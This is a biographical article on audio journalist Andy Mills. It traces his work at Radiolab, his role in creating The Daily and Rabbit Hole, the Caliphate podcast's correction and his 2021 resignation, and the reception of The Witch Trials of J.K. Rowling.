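# Andy Mills: audio journalist, co-creator of The Daily and co-founder of Longview

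## From Radiolab to The New York Times: The Daily and Rabbit Hole

Andy Mills is an American audio journalist. He worked on the public radio programme Radiolab, helped create The Daily, the weekday news podcast of The New York Times, and later founded the audio journalism company Longview with Matthew Boll. His main jobs and shows came in this order:

- 2012 or earlier to 2016: producer at Radiolab, a programme of the New York public radio station WNYC.
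- 2016 to 2021: producer at The New York Times, where he worked on The Daily (2017), Caliphate (2018) and Rabbit Hole (2020).
- February 2021: resignation from the Times, after the paper had corrected Caliphate and after renewed complaints about his conduct at WNYC, where he admitted to missteps, as the Florida station WUSF (2021) reported.
- 2023: The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling, for The Free Press, the media company that Bari Weiss founded.
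- 2024: Reflector, an independent podcast with Boll.
- 2025: The Last Invention, Longview's series on the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

A producer's work in audio journalism includes planning and recording a story, choosing the tape (the recorded sound that listeners will hear), editing, and often writing the script. Some producers also speak on air, as Mills does, but the host leads the programme and the reporter gathers the facts. Most of the shows on the list are narrative podcasts, which are audio documentaries with scenes and characters, usually over several episodes. The Daily is a news programme, though its makers borrowed heavily from the documentary form.

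### Into audio

Mills grew up in a small town with no cinema or theatre group, and he wanted to be a preacher. In an interview, *The twists and turns of audio storytelling with Andy Mills*, he explained that a preacher was the nearest thing the town had to a storyteller and made people feel "connected to a bigger story". At a Christian university he grew more curious about other faiths and less attached to his own. He left without graduating, according to the summary of a later podcast interview, Uncertain Things' *From Jesus Christ to the New York Times*.

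He then followed a friend to South Sudan and spent a year there as a research journalist for an aid organisation. He found it hard to convey the emotion of what people told him, including their tears and cracking voices. Back home he took a job painting houses, listened to the documentary programme This American Life while he worked, and concluded that he should record people for hours and then edit. He started making stories in his apartment and sending them to people whose work he admired, which got him a job at Radiolab. WNYC's earliest listed credits for him date from December 2012.

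Radiolab's hosts in those years, Jad Abumrad and Robert Krulwich, mostly told stories about science. Mills's credits on WNYC's page *Andy Mills* include episodes on whether to exterminate mosquitoes, the 5,300-year-old Iceman found in the Alps, pills that treat addiction, and cybercrime. He took from the programme an idea its staff called "emotional information", which means what an experience was like, such as how it felt to open a letter rather than what the letter said. Radiolab's producers tried to recreate such moments so that listeners would go through them too.

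Mills narrated Radiolab's *The Skull* (2014), about the Taung Child, a roughly two-million-year-old fossil from South Africa with a small, ape-sized brain and a humanlike face. The accepted view was that a big cat had killed the child. Lee Berger, a researcher in Johannesburg, thought an eagle had done it, but a paper he and a colleague published in 1995 persuaded few people. Years later, he found jagged marks inside the skull's eye sockets, like those eagles leave when they pluck out the eyes of small mammals.

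Mills takes several minutes to reach this discovery. Berger is at home in his study at nine in the evening, reading an academic paper about eagles, when he stops at a picture of a primate's skull. He drives to the laboratory and, alone in the fossil vault, opens the safe, turns over the Taung Child's small face and sees the same marks. The two men tell the story in alternating fragments. Berger gives the time, the place and the experience, while Mills links these together and explains the paper, and the listener learns the fact when Berger does. Berger then connects the story to the listener's own instincts, suggesting that people flinch when a shadow passes overhead because creatures like the Taung Child died when they failed to look up.

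The evidence in this case doesn't depend on how the story is told, because the marks are in the bone and another scientist can open the safe and look. But the technique itself includes no check on whether a story is true, and a well-made scene of discovery is just as gripping if the discovery never happened. The lack of a check matters more when a story depends on somebody's word.

Mills also cared about scoring, which means setting music under and between the voices in a story. In *On Scoring Radio*, Mills (2014) recalled playing a draft for Jacob Boll, a musician friend, who said the woman in it spoke mostly in the key of C and suggested starting from there. Mills wrote that he had published nothing since then without a musician's feedback or collaboration.

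### The Daily

The Times was just starting to build an audio staff when it hired Mills in 2016. Its plan for the year, which the journalism site Nieman Lab published, was to assemble a team and launch several news and opinion podcasts, supported at first by advertising. Mills later called himself the paper's first full-time audio producer, in a letter that Fox News quoted, and remembered the department as an old closet on the sixteenth floor with foam panels glued to the walls. Lisa Tobin took over the department in August 2016, according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. Her broad brief was to work out what the newspaper should sound like, which she expected to take months.

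Mills joined The New York Times partly because he thought people in the city, where he now lived, had the wrong idea about those he had grown up with in the countryside. He spoke of a growing "bigotry" among city people towards views they didn't share, and he saw it in American journalism too. He also arrived with the idea that became Caliphate, a series about the Islamic State.

Mills and Theo Balcomb, two of the people who devised The Daily, give different accounts of its origins. Mills recalls that a daily talk show was one possibility under discussion, that nobody had an established format for it, and that Donald Trump's taking office made the work urgent. Balcomb was working at All Things Considered, the afternoon news programme of the public network NPR, when the Times advertised for an executive producer in audio. She applied with a memo listing the shows she would make in the first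 year, starting with a daily news podcast. The Times did not give her that job, but she told The Noise Gate in 2025 (*Co-creator of The Daily makes her next move*) that somebody later called to ask whether she wanted to make the daily show. She joined in January 2017, a month before the launch, and found herself "inventing the show day by day" with Tobin, Mills and the host, Michael Barbaro, until then a political reporter.

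These accounts are compatible if the decision to make a daily podcast is treated separately from the discovery of how it should sound. Balcomb makes the more specific claim about the decision, and Mills's version leaves room for it. The documents support Mills's account of the format. Balcomb now recalls that the show was always meant to be "one story, done right". Yet the announcement before the launch, as reported in MediaPost's *'NYT' To Launch 'Daily' Podcast With Michael Barbaro*, promised two to four stories in 15 to 20 minutes, along with text messages from the host. Barbaro (2017), in *Get Ready for The Daily, Your Audio News Report*, offered listeners fifteen minutes a day of something that was not quite a podcast, radio or the newspaper. Mills says that the team tried several things before it "stumbled into" the format that stuck. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, likewise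 described the show's beginnings as "kind of an accident".

The Daily first aired on 1 February 2017, with an episode about Trump's nomination of Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. According to Nieman Lab's *With its new daily podcast, The New York Times attempts to break...* (2017), the team wanted intimacy, with journalists working through a story in real time and talking about how they had reported it. In the format that followed, Barbaro interviews one Times reporter about one story, and the producers edit the conversation together with archive sound and music. Mills describes the ideal guest as a reporter who is "somewhat living" the story, as close to it as anybody can be. This applies Radiolab's idea of emotional information to news, with the reporter in Berger's place, and Mills says he brought the idea with him. Balcomb stresses that a podcast has no broadcast clock, so the team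 didn't have to keep reminding listeners who was speaking and could let an episode run longer if the story deserved it.

"Co-creator" here means that Mills was one of the four people who worked out the show together around its launch, not that he had the idea or was in charge. Paula Szuchman, a later director of audio at the Times, called Tobin the "chief architect" of The Daily in a memo that Ahmed reprinted in *NY Times expands Audio team*. Nieman Lab reported that Dean Baquet, then the paper's executive editor, credited Sam Dolnick and Kinsey Wilson, the former digital chief who had championed audio. Mills wrote in the 2021 letter that he "helped create" the show with the other three, which is about what the evidence supports.

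After a year, *The Daily* had more than one million listeners a day and had been the most-downloaded new show of 2017 on Apple Podcasts, according to MPR News' programme page, *The Daily*. In 2018 it won a duPont-Columbia University Award, a major American prize for broadcast and audio journalism. A radio edition began on 16 stations that April, when the podcast had 4.5 million different listeners a month, according to Podnews' *The New York Times and APM launch The Daily*. Downloads reached one billion after 691 episodes, as Tobin, Balcomb and Barbaro announced in *"The Daily" Hits One Billion Downloads*, which suggests a date of autumn 2019 at five episodes a week. Goldenberg's *Tuned In* gave a daily audience of more than 4 million for early 2021, while Barnard College put the show at over 2 million downloads a day in August 2022. These last two figures do not necessarily mean that the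 audience halved, because listeners and downloads are different measures.

### Rabbit Hole

Rabbit Hole began in April 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home and online, and ran for eight episodes of about half an hour each. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, reported and hosted the series. Mills produced it with four colleagues and joined Roose on air. The project came after several mass shootings linked to online radicalisation, including the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

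Roose's argument concerns YouTube's recommendation system, the software that chooses which videos to offer a viewer next. From 2012, the company tuned it largely to increase the time people spent watching videos. Such a system learns from each viewer's behaviour what will keep that viewer watching. If somewhat more provocative videos hold attention better, it will tend to offer them, then base its next recommendations on the viewer's updated history. Over months, a person could move in small steps to much more provocative videos without anybody at the company intending it. Roose calls this the rabbit hole effect.

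The first three episodes follow one man, Caleb Cain, who gave Roose his YouTube history, a record of more than 12,000 videos. Cain began with commentary on video games, then moved on to the podcaster Joe Rogan and later to far-right figures such as Stefan Molyneux. He eventually moved left, again with the help of YouTube videos. The history is far better evidence than Cain's memory because it records what he watched and in what order. It is weaker evidence of what caused his views to change, since a man who was becoming interested in far-right politics for his own reasons might have watched much the same videos. One person's history also can't show how common such political shifts are.

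For the fourth episode, Roose interviewed Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive. YouTube had already announced, in January 2019, that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. At the end of that year it reported that the time Americans spent watching such videos, when recommended from channels they did not subscribe to, had fallen by 70 per cent. The interview gave the company's side, though an executive can speak to policy better than to the software's effect on a particular viewer. Later episodes covered the YouTube star PewDiePie and the QAnon conspiracy theory. Vanity Fair, The Atlantic and Teen Vogue put the series on their lists of the year's best or defining podcasts.

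Researchers have tested the causal claim with much larger samples, and most of the results go against its strong form. One study from just before the series supported it. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) traced people through more than 72 million comments and found that many who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented on milder ones. Cain followed the same path, but neither the comments nor his history shows what caused it. In *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube*, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used the browsing records of some 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The far-right audience was small, many of its members reached the videos from outside YouTube, and the researchers found no sign that recommendations were systematically driving people to them.

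Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the YouTube recommendations shown to about 1,200 Americans in 2020. Extremist channels drew most of their views from a small group who already subscribed to them or to similar channels and had previously scored high on racial and gender resentment. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to anyone else. These data were collected after the 2019 change, so they cannot rule out a stronger effect in the years when Cain was watching. The browsing records cover those years but don't include the recommendations each viewer saw.

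Experiments with automated accounts have given more mixed results. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 of them on political videos and found that the recommendations leaned towards each account's politics, most strongly for accounts on the right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had bots copy real people's viewing histories and then follow only the recommendations. On average, the bots watched less partisan content than the people they had copied, which suggests that heavy partisans were choosing more partisan videos than the software recommended.

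There is little evidence that YouTube has a rabbit hole effect on ordinary viewers. Cain's own account may still be right, since an average over hundreds of thousands of people can hide a few whom recommendations did draw in. The influence of the videos themselves is a separate question. New Zealand's official inquiry into the Christchurch attack concluded in late 2020 that YouTube had been a more important source of information and inspiration for the gunman than extreme right-wing websites.

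## Caliphate, its correction and the resignation from the Times

Caliphate was a narrative podcast about the Islamic State, the extremist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014. The New York Times released its twelve episodes in the spring of 2018, a little over a year after The Daily began. They followed Rukmini Callimachi, the paper's best-known terrorism reporter, as she tried to understand the group through people who had joined it. The series won a Peabody Award, one of the highest American honours in broadcasting. Its central source was a Canadian who said he had executed people in Syria. In December 2020 the Times concluded that the episodes based on his account did not meet its standards for accuracy.

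### Making the series

According to The New York Times' *New York Times Says ‘Caliphate’ Podcast Fell Short of Standards*, the concept for *Caliphate* came from Mills, Lisa Tobin and Sam Dolnick, the assistant managing editor who oversaw the audio team. The credits list Mills as producer and as a reporter alongside Callimachi, a larger role than a producer usually has. He also spoke on air often enough for The Washington Post to call him a co-host, in a story that also ran in News India Times as *New York Times says ‘Caliphate’ podcast on ISIS didn’t meet its standards*. He travelled to Iraq with Callimachi and later gave the Peabody acceptance speech, Jezebel reported.

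Mills described the form as a series of risks. Caliphate had no traditional host and no signposting, the lines that tell listeners where they are and what is coming next, so the plot had to keep them oriented. The sixth episode, transcribed in Simon Says' *Caliphate Chapter 6*, opens with Callimachi and Mills discussing whether a call went straight to voicemail. Mills asks her to explain on microphone what is happening, whereas a host on a conventional programme would have read the explanation from a script. Listeners learn only then that the podcast's source has broken off contact, telling Callimachi that Canadian intelligence officers had just questioned him at home.

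In *The twists and turns of audio storytelling with Andy Mills*, Mills said that Callimachi was the main character of Caliphate and that he was partly just documenting her. He kept her dark humour in the series and urged her not to perform the solemn war correspondent, because he wanted listeners to feel close to her. This approach applied Radiolab's idea of emotional information to an investigation. But listeners who feel close to a reporter tend to share her trust in a source, and Caliphate had no narrator outside the story to tell them which parts the Times had established.

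### Chaudhry's story and the doubts about it

The series opens with audio from an interview that Callimachi recorded in Canada in 2016. A man calling himself Abu Huzayfah tells her that Islamic State recruits practised killing on dolls. In later episodes he describes taking part in lashings and killing two people, one by stabbing him in the heart. His real name was Shehroze Chaudhry, and he lived in the Toronto area.

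Chaudhry had given a different account to the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) in September 2017, when he said he had witnessed extreme violence but did not mention taking part. On 11 May 2018, after the episode about the killings caused an uproar in the Canadian parliament, the CBC published another interview in which he denied killing anyone. He said he had been "childish" and had described what he saw.

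To explain the change in Chaudhry's story, Callimachi told the CBC that she had reached him before the police or other journalists did, when he thought he had escaped notice. This is plausible, but Chaudhry would have had reason to retract his confession once the authorities were interested, whether it was true or invented. His denials therefore couldn't settle which version was true, and the Times needed evidence that did not come from him.

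Senior editors had raised this problem before the series came out. In March 2018, after reading draft scripts, the international editor, Michael Slackman, called members of the team to a meeting with Dolnick and Matthew Purdy, a deputy managing editor. Slackman and Purdy said parts of the series relied too heavily on Chaudhry's uncorroborated word and told the team to pause until it had done more reporting.

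Smith (2020), in *Canada arrest of alleged hoaxer casts doubt over NYT podcast ‘Caliphate’*, described the search that followed. Ben Smith, then the Times's media columnist, interviewed more than two dozen people at the paper. Callimachi hired Derek Henry Flood, a freelance journalist in northern Syria, to ask about Abu Huzayfah in the market at Manbij, a town the Islamic State had lost two years earlier. Flood told Smith that she wanted only material that narrowly supported Abu Huzayfah's stories. Other Times reporters asked defectors from the group about him, but they had never heard of him. Malachy Browne, who worked on visual investigations, confirmed that an image on Chaudhry's phone had been taken in Syria, but not that Chaudhry had been there.

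The most helpful evidence came from Eric Schmitt, a Times reporter, who said on the podcast that two American officials at different agencies had told him Chaudhry was a member of the Islamic State. According to Smith's sources at the paper, Schmitt and his colleagues never established why the officials believed this, or whether they had any evidence beyond Chaudhry's own social media posts. If they had only those posts, their statements did not independently corroborate his account. The first episode came out about a month after the editors' warning.

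The team also added an episode about the discrepancies, "Chapter Six: Paper Trail", which appeared on 24 May 2018. In it Callimachi says she had a sinking feeling when stamps in Chaudhry's passport suggested he had misled her about where he was at certain times. The team then tries to work out how his story might fit together if the dates were different. *'New York Times' Retracts Core Of Hit Podcast Series 'Caliphate' On ISIS*, a report by NPR's David Folkenflik on Delaware Public Media, recounts that one audio editor supported the revised timeline by invoking Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. But an invented story would have explained the false dates at least as simply.

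The series did air real doubts, and the Times later relied on this in its defence, but the doubts were mostly about when Chaudhry had been in Syria. Smith pointed out that the whole series was still presented on the assumption that he was not making everything up.

### The arrest and the correction

Canadian police arrested Chaudhry on 25 September 2020 and charged him with perpetrating a terrorist hoax. The Times at first stood by the series, and a spokeswoman said uncertainty about his story was "central to every episode" that featured him. Within days the paper announced a review. A group led by the investigations editor Dean Murphy examined how the team had reported, edited and checked the series, while another led by the national security correspondent Mark Mazzetti investigated Chaudhry.

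The Times published the results on 18 December 2020. Mazzetti's reporters found a history of misrepresentation and no corroboration of the atrocities. Baquet, the executive editor, told NPR that the paper had no evidence Chaudhry had ever been to Syria, let alone killed anyone there. But American officials cautioned the reporters that it was nearly impossible to be certain he had never entered the country. The criminal case ended in October 2021, when Chaudhry admitted lying and prosecutors dropped the charge, according to Shah, Korde-Samos and colleagues in *The Caliphate Conundrum*.

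In its editors' note, the Times wrote that an editor who knew the subject should have been regularly involved in Caliphate, and that the paper should have pressed harder to verify Chaudhry's claims before giving one man's account such weight. It also wrote that Times journalists had been "too credulous" about the steps they took to verify the story and "dismissive" of the lack of corroboration for essential parts of it.

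The Times left the episodes online but added a correction, read by Barbaro of The Daily, to the start of each. It also added an episode to the feed in which Barbaro interviewed Baquet about the failure. The Washington Post judged that the correction fell short of a full retraction. When NPR asked Baquet whether it was a retraction, he paused and said that it was for the parts about Chaudhry. Callimachi and Mills had also made chapters that did not depend on Chaudhry, about documents found in Mosul and a Yazidi girl's return from captivity.

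The Times offered to return the Peabody, and the awards' director accepted. The Overseas Press Club withdrew its prize. The Pulitzer board removed Caliphate from its list of 2019 finalists, as reported in Mediaite's *NY Times Producer Andy Mills Resigns Amid Continued Caliphate Fallout*.

In the Columbia Journalism Review, Gabriel Snyder asked why the correction had taken so long, given that Chaudhry had publicly withdrawn his confession while the series was still coming out. Baquet replied that the Times was obliged to do its own reporting before drawing a conclusion. His reply explains the three months after the arrest, but not why the paper declined to reopen the story in the two years before it.

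### Who was responsible

Baquet called the affair "an institutional failing" and included himself in the blame. He said the Times's most senior editors normally scrutinize big investigations heavily, but neither he nor his deputies had done so here. The review found that audio journalists had less oversight from upper-level editors than the newspaper's reporters did. Baquet told NPR that editors had deferred to the audio team, relied on Callimachi's authority, and were "so in love" with the story that they did not listen to the evidence against it. He added that Murphy had found no dishonesty and no attempt by the team to deceive editors or listeners.

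This account is persuasive about the structure but omits part of the sequence. Slackman and Purdy scrutinised the scripts and identified the weakness that later brought the series down. The failure came afterwards, when the paper went ahead with an unexplained statement from two officials and an extra episode in place of the missing proof.

In his resignation letter of February 2021, Mills wrote that the Times's leaders had told the team that the paper had an internal system for checking stories of this kind, and "that system broke down". He also wrote that nobody had blamed the production team. By his account, leaders told its members during the review that their journalism had been rigorous and careful, and one senior editor told him, "I won't let you blame yourself."

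Mills and Baquet agree that the system broke down. The reassurance Mills recalls is much harder to reconcile with the editors' note, which the Times summarised as faulting the Caliphate team for a lack of "skepticism and rigor" about Chaudhry. Editors may have been kinder in private than in print, or they may have seen the production staff as separate from the reporting, although Mills had a reporting credit.

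Critics argue that the team wanted the story to be true. Folkenflik reported that the reporters and producers looked for ways Chaudhry's account could still be true, even when confronted with contradictions. This matches Flood's description of his assignment. In Canadaland's *Califail* (2021), Laila Al-Arian, an executive producer at Al Jazeera, argued that biases in the reporting had contributed to the error. Smith concluded that Callimachi had delivered what the paper's most senior leaders asked for, with their support.

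Critics also complained that the consequences were unequal. The Times took Callimachi off the terrorism beat and later moved her to higher education, while Mills kept his job. Callimachi apologised publicly, saying that she had caught some of Chaudhry's lies and should have caught others. Kelsey Padgett, a producer who had worked with Mills at Radiolab, told Jezebel that it "says a lot" that his female counterpart had taken all the public scrutiny.

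Callimachi was the expert whose judgment the editors had trusted, which was a reason to treat her and Mills differently. But Mills helped conceive the series, shared the reporting credit and shaped the episodes, so he also shares responsibility for how much they rested on one man. A checking system inside the paper did not excuse either of them from testing the story. Baquet declined to tell NPR whether anyone else would be reprimanded or reassigned, so the difference in treatment went unexplained at the time.

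### The resignation

Mills hosted an episode of The Daily in the week after the correction. The Times later said that staff had recorded it in advance and that the timing was a mistake, but the episode drew attention to how little had changed for him.

On 11 January 2021 the Public Radio Program Directors Association sent the Times a letter of complaint. Representatives of 26 stations that carried The Daily had signed it, according to Fox News. They objected that Barbaro had contacted other journalists about their coverage of Caliphate, and that he was the wrong person to interview Baquet. Jezebel noted that Barbaro was engaged to the series' executive producer. The stations also criticised the paper for reassigning Callimachi "while giving greater visibility to her white male counterpart Andy Mills".

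Dolnick replied that the Times had handled a significant lapse "with accountability". He conceded that the episode Mills hosted had sent an unintended signal and said that the paper would review any allegations of misconduct against Mills. Jezebel reported that at least four stations had dropped The Daily in protest by the end of January.

These allegations mostly concerned Mills's years at WNYC. New York magazine had first reported them in February 2018, in an article by Boris Kachka about harassment and bullying at the station. According to Jezebel's summary of the article, WNYC's human resources department had investigated Mills and marked the matter resolved after he signed a statement of reprimand and did an hour of behavioural training. Mills apologised in print, and his female boss at the Times vouched for his ability to work with women. Little else happened until late December 2020,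 when Padgett heard him on The Daily and began writing publicly about his conduct.

Several former colleagues and acquaintances then spoke under their own names. Padgett told Jezebel that Mills had repeatedly said at work that she was hired only because of her gender, and that he had poured a full beer on her head at an after-work event. Stephanie Foo, a former producer at This American Life, said Mills had told her in front of a group that Radiolab didn't hire women because they couldn't use the editing software Pro Tools. She said he called her to complain after his bosses admonished him for it, though she had not reported him. Briana Breen, a freelance producer, wrote that he had taken credit for Caliphate at a dinner and insulted Callimachi.

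Radiolab published an apology on 7 January for how it had handled Mills's behaviour. The next day Erik Wemple, The Washington Post's media critic, described the allegations in a column. According to Mediaite's summary, they included an unwanted back massage, talking over female colleagues and presenting other people's ideas as his own, as well as the drink and the remarks about hiring. Jamison York, who had supervised Mills at Radiolab, said in a statement quoted by the Post that Mills had used the show "as a means to mistreat people".

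Mills resigned on 5 February 2021 and posted a long letter on his website. He admitted that during his time at WNYC he had earned a reputation as a flirt at public radio gatherings, given a colleague a back rub during a team meeting, and poured a drink on a co-worker's head at a party. He wrote that he looked back on all three with "extraordinary regret and embarrassment". He also conceded that he could be overly zealous and talk over people.

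He said that WNYC had punished him at the time by warning him to behave more professionally or look for work elsewhere, sending him to a workplace trainer, and denying him the promotion from production assistant to producer that he had been working towards. By his account, he apologised to the people he knew he had upset, worked there for nearly two more years without further incident, and told his bosses at the Times about all this when it hired him in 2016. Both his account and New York magazine's describe a formal reprimand and some training, though his makes the consequences sound heavier.

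Mills disputed much of the rest. He wrote that posts on Twitter had replaced his real shortcomings with "gross exaggerations and baseless claims", including that he was a predator. In the passages of the letter that news outlets quoted, he specifically addressed the back rub and the drink, but not the alleged remarks about why women were or were not hired. TheWrap's *NY Times’ ‘Caliphate’ Producer Andy Mills Resigns After Resurfaced Misconduct Accusations* described him as accused of sexual harassment and workplace misconduct. In February 2022 the site added an update saying Mills had written to it to say that WNYC reprimanded him for "Unprofessional Workplace Behavior" and that he had never committed sexual harassment.

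Mills wrote that he was leaving because the online campaign had grown to include some Times staff and he thought going was best for him and his team. He said Caliphate was not the reason, according to Poynter (2021). But his resignation is hard to separate from the series, because his own letter traces the renewed attention to people asking why he had escaped punishment for it. His departure may also not have been entirely his own choice. Mediaite noted a report earlier that week by the journalist Yashar Ali that the Times had deactivated Mills's email and messaging accounts. The paper declined to comment on the report. The Daily Beast's *NYT’s ‘Caliphate’ Producer Andy Mills Resigns Amid Fallout Over Debunked Show* quoted from a note to staff in which Baquet and the managing editor, Joseph Kahn, announced the resignation and stressed the need for a workplace where people could raise complaints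 and trust the paper to examine them fairly.

Mills has since returned to the subject in several long interviews. In February 2024 he discussed what the podcast Blocked and Reported called "the scandal that nearly killed his career". A month later Jesse Brown, whose outlet Canadaland had criticised Caliphate, interviewed him for *The Witch Trials Of Andy Mills* (2024). That summer he talked about the series and the culture of the Times with Nick Gillespie of Reason magazine.

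Mills's interviewers have explained his departure differently. Gillespie, in *Andy Mills on Quitting The New York Times*, attributed it to "the Caliphate controversy and related issues", and Brown's programme to a combination of Caliphate and attacks on Twitter. The Australian broadcaster Josh Szeps called it a "cancel-culture frenzy". That fits the online pressure Mills described in his letter, but WNYC had reprimanded him, and New York magazine had published the complaints, years before that pressure began.

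## The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling and Reflector

After leaving the Times in February 2021, Mills teamed up with Bari Weiss, an opinion writer who had resigned from the paper in 2020 with a public letter accusing colleagues of bullying her over her views. The Daily Beast's *NY Times Outcasts Bari Weiss and Andy Mills Teaming Up* reported in 2021 that Weiss was close to a deal for a large podcast project and had enlisted Mills, a friend. Neither answered the site's questions. Weiss's newsletter grew into The Free Press, which published Mills's first major series since the Times, The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling, in February and March 2023.

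### How the series came about

The project began with a letter from its host, Megan Phelps-Roper. She grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with anti-gay signs, and left it in 2012. She partly credits strangers who argued with her patiently on Twitter for changing her mind. In 2022 she wrote to Rowling, the author of the Harry Potter books, proposing a conversation "seeking to understand her perspective and those of her critics", as she put it in her announcement of the series, reproduced in She Seeks Nonfiction's *The Insidious Transphobia of “The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling”* (2023). Rowling invited Phelps-Roper to her home in Scotland.

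By then Rowling had been in a public dispute about sex and gender for more than two years. In 2019 she supported Maya Forstater, who had lost her job after tweeting that people cannot change sex. In 2020 she objected on Twitter to the phrase "people who menstruate" and then published an essay about her concerns. Current (2023) summarised them in a review of the podcast: she wants a higher bar than a verbal declaration before transgender women may enter women's bathrooms and prisons, fears that some young people transition too early, and thinks people should be able to voice such concerns without reprisal. Many fans and several actors from the films condemned her statements as transphobic.

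The credits for The Free Press' *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling* list Mills, Phelps-Roper and Matthew Boll as producers of all seven episodes, with Candace Mittel Kahn joining them for the sixth, but don't specify what each producer did. Canadaland later introduced Mills by calling it "his series" and describing him as one of the few journalists to gain Rowling's trust. That gives him too much credit, since Phelps-Roper approached Rowling, interviewed her and narrated the series.

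The series suited The Free Press, though nobody there seems to have given a single reason for publishing it. Weiss already knew Mills, and Phelps-Roper was on the staff. The Conversation's *Witch trials, TERF wars and the voice of conscience* noted that the company had just run a whistleblower's account of an American gender clinic for children. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, sponsored the series.

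### From book bans to the tweets

The first two episodes came out on 21 February 2023, and the rest followed weekly until 28 March. Each lasts about an hour. In the first, Rowling describes her life before fame, including her mother's death, poverty as a single parent, and a violent husband who withheld pages of the Harry Potter manuscript to keep her from leaving.

The second episode goes back to the 1990s, when Christian parents in the United States accused the books of promoting witchcraft and tried to remove them from school libraries. Phelps-Roper interviewed lawyers from both sides of a court case over one such ban, which the parents' side lost on free speech grounds. She also asked a former clergyman whether the parents had been part of a moral panic, and he said they had. The Conversation pointed out that the rulings from those years now help protect LGBTQ books from religious campaigners.

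Episode three covers the early internet and the Harry Potter fans who gathered there. The fourth describes the growth of the trans rights movement in the 2010s and the resistance it met from some feminists. Opponents call these feminists TERFs, short for trans-exclusionary radical feminists, though many of them prefer "gender critical". The journalist Helen Lewis says in an interview that "TERF" is basically "witch". Rowling sets out her own position in the fifth episode, calling the activist movement "powerful, insidious, misogynistic" and likening it to the Death Eaters, the fascists of her novels.

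Two transgender critics of Rowling appear in the sixth episode. Natalie Wynn makes video essays on YouTube as ContraPoints, and Noah is a teenager who had loved the books. Wynn distinguishes between direct bigotry, such as Westboro's open contempt, and an indirect kind in which people say they are only concerned or asking questions. In the last episode, Phelps-Roper puts this argument and other objections to Rowling. She also talks to a historian about the Salem witch trials, who explains that most of the judges believed they were doing good for their community.

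### Praise, criticism and replies

Favourable reviewers liked the attention the series gave to people on opposing sides. The Conversation's reviewer, writing about the first two episodes, found the interviews with the lawyers sympathetic and said they raised the question of whether a person can be wrong and still deserve tolerance. The reviewer added that gender-critical people could be furiously righteous too, and hoped later episodes would test whether Rowling applied her belief in doubt to her own allies. Lu (2023), in *J.K. Rowling's Moment of Truth*, thought Rowling had acquitted herself well and found her fight "oddly inspiring", which praises Rowling more than the journalism. Russell Moore wrote in Christianity Today that three friends from different social circles had recommended the podcast to him.

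Other reviewers were unmoved or hostile. In *Does The Witch Trials of JK Rowling say anything new?*, Cunliffe (2023) was weary of the saga and doubted that seven episodes would change any minds. Vulture's *Can Anyone Trust The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling?*, published in the launch week, judged that the makers had produced a sermon despite saying they wanted a conversation. In *Why Is Anyone Still Listening to J.K. Rowling?*, published the day after the finale, Bradley (2023) called the ideas behind Rowling's views predictable and in some cases debunked.

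In *Listening to The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling is exhausting work*, Monica Hesse of The Washington Post disputed a factual claim from the podcast's third episode. Phelps-Roper says in the episode that Milo Yiannopoulos, a right-wing provocateur, went from "relative obscurity" to political talk shows after colleges barred him in 2016 and 2017, and she uses him to show that silencing speakers backfires. But he is a poor example, because he was already well known, and in February 2017 he lost a book contract and his job at the website Breitbart after recordings emerged of him appearing to condone sex between men and boys.

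Wynn wrote the most detailed criticism. According to The Mary Sue, Phelps-Roper told Wynn that she had already confronted Rowling with points from a ContraPoints video, so it seemed right to talk to Wynn as well. Wynn later said the interview was so invasive it made her cry, according to PinkNews' *Trans YouTuber explains why she ‘broke down and cried’* (2023). She disavowed the podcast when The Free Press announced it with an essay by Phelps-Roper and a photograph of protesters holding a "Rot in Hell Rowling" sign. In the essay, excerpted in RealClearBooks' *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling* (2023), Phelps-Roper doubted that many local libraries would now let Rowling give a reading.

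After the last episode, Wynn published a long video response, transcribed as ContraPoints' *The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling*. Her main complaint is that the makers argued through arrangement and sound while denying that they were arguing anything. A recording of one protester screaming abuse recurs through the series, often followed by mournful chanting. The second episode's account of book burnings by Christians prepares listeners to hear Rowling's later critics as another mob. Trans people who disagree with Rowling are not heard until episode six, and the series ends with Rowling saying that doing the right thing matters more than being popular.

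To show how this works, Wynn tells the story of Anita Bryant twice. Bryant, a singer, led a campaign in 1977 to repeal a Florida county's ban on discrimination against gay people. The second telling makes Bryant the victim by dwelling on her poor childhood, her unhappy marriage, the death threats and the end of her career. These details are true but don't bear on whether gay people should have lost their protection. Wynn also objects to the comparison between the two campaigns against Rowling. Many trans people believe that Rowling's influence affects their access to healthcare and public places, which is a different kind of grievance from a fear of fictional spells. In a statement to Wynn, Noah similarly said that how people treat Rowling should come second to preserving gender care for the young.

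Wynn takes responsibility for agreeing to the interview and doesn't accuse Phelps-Roper of misleading her. She agrees that compassion is usually the best way to change somebody's mind, but she thinks Phelps-Roper puts too much weight on reforming bigots and too little on protecting the people they target. She also points out that, according to Phelps-Roper's memoir, the crisis that drove Phelps-Roper from Westboro began when church elders mistreated her mother, so reasoned argument on Twitter was only part of why she left.

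While the series was coming out, Phelps-Roper answered complaints of bias by asking people to wait for the other perspectives in later episodes. She called the title "ambiguous" and said she and Rowling had talked at length about how to tell a just cause from a moral panic. When an article reported that Rowling had equated trans people with Death Eaters, the podcast's publicists asked for a correction, because Rowling had spoken only of the activist movement. Rowling said she had never claimed on the podcast to be the victim of a witch hunt.

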